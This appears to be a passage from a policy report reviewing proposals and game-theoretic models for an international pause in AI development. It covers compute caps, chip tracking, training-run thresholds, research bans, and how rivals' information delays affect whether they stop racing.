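Stopping compute growth is the surest way to keep the catch-up time from falling. If both countries' compute stopped growing when the pause began, we estimate that Gan's follower would need about 15 months to catch up, however late it started. The response time would then no longer limit how long the agreement could last, though better algorithms could still shorten the catch-up time.

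*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists production caps on chips among the tools for a global pause. It would combine these caps with a registry that tracks chips from factory to user and with built-in hardware limits that prevent chips from running training jobs above a set size. The built-in limits would not stop the stock of chips from growing, but they would make it harder to use for a secret program. Some of this hardware does not exist yet.

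The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would also restrict algorithm research. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. By 2025, developers had already released several models whose training exceeded the 10^24 limit. A coalition led by the US and China would locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor their use. People could keep using current AI models.

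The limits on research matter because a fixed limit on training becomes weaker as algorithms improve. If efficiency kept growing sixfold a year, after three years a training run of 10^24 operations would achieve as much as a run of about 2 × 10^26 operations does today. At half the usual rate of progress, it would still match a run of about 1.5 × 10^25. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts lower the limit whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before. This works only if the experts learn about the improvement, so it does little about algorithms that a country keeps secret.

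Scher and colleagues would instead prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely partly on whistleblowers. Such a ban is much harder to check than the number of chips, because a small team can test an idea without a large data center. But the limits on chips also help, since some improvements don't show up in small experiments.

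The pause Scher and colleagues propose could last for decades, far longer than the one in Plan A, so other countries matter more. They expect that an agreement between only the US and China would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next country caught up. They propose sanctions and export controls against countries that stay out, and disruption of dangerous projects if necessary. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and that advances in AI could make it less effective.

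### When rivals respond to each other

In Gan's simulations, the follower races along a fixed path whatever the leader does. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that each decide when to stop, and the model may also describe two countries. Advancing the technology risks a disaster that ends profits for everyone, and the danger disappears once both have stopped. If each sees immediately when the other stops, and knows the other is rational, they stop after a limited amount of progress. When the risk is high, each wants to stop as long as the other does too.

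If news of a stop arrives late, each company would rather let the other stop first, because the one that stops loses ground while its rival continues and the danger remains. When news is slow enough, both may race until a disaster occurs. When it is fast, they stop soon after the point where they would have stopped with perfect information, and the expected extra progress is roughly proportional to the delay.

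Faster news can also hurt if the companies distrust each other. Fudenberg and Koh give an example, restated here with a year as the unit of time, in which each company sees only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. If news takes more than about 2.3 years on average, two willing companies can agree to stop at the same moment, because waiting for proof would take too long. If it takes between about 7 months and 2.3 years, each prefers to wait for proof, and neither stops. If it takes less than about 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival will soon notice and follow.

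Gan, by contrast, finds that better monitoring helps as long as the countries can afford it. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh study how rivals come to stop, while Gan mostly studies how to keep them from starting again. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is irreversible, so there is no overhang. In Gan's game, the threat to restart sustains the agreement. A government negotiating a pause would have to both get rivals to stop and keep them from restarting. It could make the first easier by having both sides stop on the same date, with inspections already running.

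In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study how the number of competitors affects risk. Companies divide limited resources between speed and safety, and each hopes to be the first to build AI that matches people at most tasks. With more companies, the industry puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and the risk rises. Beyond a certain number, companies keep racing even though they expect winning to do them more harm than good. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026) explains in its account of the study that a company suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it joins the race, so it may as well try to win.

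In this model, a company that credibly commits to going slowly leads its rivals to slow down too. If countries behave the same way, Gan's 29 percent for a lone pause is too pessimistic, because the follower would not keep racing at full speed. But a leader whose unused chips are piling up may find it hard to convince anyone that it will stay slow after the pause. A binding limit on its compute after the restart would make the promise more credible. Some rivals might also hold back without any promise. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can make companies deploy AI too early, but also that some may wait to learn from others' experiments.

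Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every company more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but can lower the risk when there are few companies, because they also spend more on safety. Restricting chips could therefore raise the risk in that case. But their result is about resources that companies use during a race, while Gan is concerned with chips that accumulate when companies are supposed to have paused. A government could therefore have good reason to limit the growth of compute during a joint pause and allow more of it afterward, if it can ensure that developers use enough of it for safety.
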